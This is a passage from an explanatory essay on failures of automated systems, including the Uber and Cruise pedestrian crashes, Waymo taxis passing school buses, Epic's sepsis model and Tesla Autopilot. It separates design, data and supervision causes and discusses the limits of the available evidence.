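But another detector might also have failed under the same rules. The rules about earlier positions, pedestrians away from crossings and delayed braking were design decisions, and a better image classifier would not have changed them. Consistently recognising the woman as a pedestrian might have prevented the crash, but if a detector had consistently classified her as a bicycle, the software might still have predicted that she would follow the lane.

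The crash therefore resulted from both an unstable classification and rules that made the instability dangerous. It illustrates why Rueß and Burton want engineers to align the uncertainty they tolerate in a model with the other components. The instability may not have come entirely from a trained model, because the system also used a set of priorities to choose between its sensors. After the crash, Uber changed how it combined data from the sensors.

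### Movement after the impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the taxi's lane but had to stop in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It began to pull over a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

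*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the facts from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. One of these, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, found no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors that Exponent did find. The taxi failed to detect the pedestrian's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Its software therefore treated the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over to the kerb, although the taxi was already in the lane next to it.

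The sensors had captured some of the missing information. The taxi's own body largely blocked its lidar's view of the woman, but a wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so a different method of processing the same images might have recognised her. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

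Requiring human approval before the taxi moved again would have prevented the dragging, even with the same detector. The taxi's recent data showed a pedestrian close to a vehicle that was about to hit her, and then the software lost track of her. Koopman argues that this should have been enough to keep the taxi stopped until Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact, approved further movement. The taxi stopped dragging her only because its software detected abnormal wheel slip, which her trapped legs had caused. Otherwise, it could have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

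The first impact had different causes. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California's rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. A more accurate model would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the car was meant to act on the prediction.

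About five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. The system did not respond because it did not consider collisions between other road users. Braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane would have avoided hitting her at all, but the system did not command braking until half a second later.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driving system and concerns only how the system behaves after a collision. Cruise updated the collision detection software and stated that the new version would have kept the taxi stationary. It listed the cause as "not reported". The recall did not address how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians before a collision, which NHTSA had been investigating after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

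### Driverless taxis and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. This rule requires less interpretation than most decisions about pedestrians, so a failure to follow it is harder to blame on an incomplete specification.

In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when Waymo's taxis illegally passed its buses. According to the district, five of these happened after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

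Waymo said that the taxi in Atlanta had approached from an angle where the lights and stop arm were not visible. If so, no method could have read the signals from the taxi's sensor data. But a careful driver might still have waited after seeing children leave a school bus, so it may have been possible to work out the correct response without seeing the signals.

The cases in Austin after the update show that the first remedy was incomplete, but their number alone does not explain why. The software might have failed to recognise the lights, which would suggest a weakness in its perception, or it might have recognised them and applied a poor rule for when to proceed. Engineers would need the taxi's internal data from each case to tell which happened.

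Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, but often because they are impatient or distracted, even though they could easily have seen the signals. Their violations are therefore weak evidence that the task is hard. The useful comparison is with an attentive person who has the same view and is trying to obey the rule. Waymo's low overall injury rate also does not rule out a specific weakness around school buses.

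### A sepsis warning in new hospitals

Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model's developers trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* how well it worked over 38,455 hospital stays at their institution.

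The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63% in Michigan. At the threshold they studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Some of the gap may exist because the researchers and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently. A model trained with one definition will tend to look worse when tested with another. Any technique trained on the same labels would have had this problem.

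Differences between patients may also matter. A later study of nine hospitals in one US network found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. Serious illnesses can produce some of the same signs as sepsis, so sepsis is probably harder to detect in these patients with any method that uses the same records.

Another possible cause is that the model's inputs included whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so these orders help to predict sepsis in old records. But a warning that depends on them may arrive only after a doctor has recognised the problem. This is a shortcut like the zebra crossing stripes, and it can also fail when a new hospital orders or records treatment differently.

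To separate these explanations, a hospital could first apply one definition of sepsis to its own records and those from the original hospitals, then compare the model's error rates within groups of patients with similar illnesses. If the rates within each group were the same across hospitals, the different mix of patients would explain the overall decline. If they were higher at the new hospital, differences in treatment, record-keeping or unmeasured illness could be responsible. The hospital could then train another model on its own records. If that model did much better on new patients when given the same information, the original model would account for at least part of the error. A comparison with doctors would be fair only if they judged the risk from the same records, before anyone had started treatment.

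Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before use. Because these changes address the label, the shortcut and the differences between hospitals together, better performance alone will not show which of these problems had caused the most errors.

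### Supervision and permitted use

The Williston crash had more to do with where Autopilot could be used than with the task or the technique. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and do not cross. The software did not enforce this, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on the road where the crash happened, which other roads crossed. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, the system would not have been in control when the truck turned, however poor its detector was.

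Tesla also checked the driver's attention by detecting hands on the wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It cited Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design allowed long periods of inattention and use outside Tesla's own guidance.

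Another Tesla driver later died in a similar crash with a truck at Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again cited overreliance on automation, and this time it said that Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use the system contributed to the crash.

Supervision mattered even more in Tempe, because Uber was testing an unfinished system that it expected to make mistakes. The operator was supposed to catch them, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

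The NTSB also traced the operator's inattention to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing camera. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

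Uber's software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings, and this was an organisational failure too. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported such pedestrians, and Uber had trained them for these encounters. The company therefore knew about the hazard but had not designed its software to anticipate it, so the unpredictability of an open environment does not explain the omission.

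After the crash, Uber put a second operator in each car and added a system that warned the driver's supervisor about inattention. A driverless taxi cannot rely on these safeguards. Cruise had remote staff, but its software moved the car before they could assess the scene.

Cruise's management also made it harder for others to learn about the crash. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives tried to show a full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise's failure to point out the dragging could have delayed measures to prevent another crash, though it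 did not cause the woman's injuries.

### Limits of the evidence

Five cases cannot show how often each source causes failures. Most of them became public because someone died, was seriously injured or recorded a dangerous event on video. They don't include errors that a driver corrected or failures that happened when nobody was in the way. Official investigations also concentrate on vehicles, so they provide little evidence about systems that give bad advice in a hospital or office.

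None of the investigators set out to divide causes between task and technique, so assigning these failures to either one requires inferences that they did not make. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future accidents and may therefore emphasise an inattentive operator even if a better detector would also have prevented the crash. Quinn Emanuel excluded questions of vehicle safety from its review and concentrated on what Cruise had told regulators.

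Important facts can also remain uncertain. Cruise's recall report describes the woman as lying on the ground in front of the taxi and limits the defect to collisions of that kind. Koopman concludes from the remote staff's accounts that she was at least partly on the taxi's bonnet before it ran over her. If so, engineers who tested the new software only with people lying on the road would not have tested it under the conditions of the accident.

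A remedy that works does not prove the cause either. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash in Tempe whether the fault lay in the classifier, the path prediction or the braking rule. Uber's successful simulation combined several software changes, so it does not show which were necessary. Engineers could find out by repeating the simulation with one change at a time, and then with different combinations.

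They would also have to check that the remedy does not create another hazard. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. But it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this result does not show that the change would be safe at the speed of the original crash.
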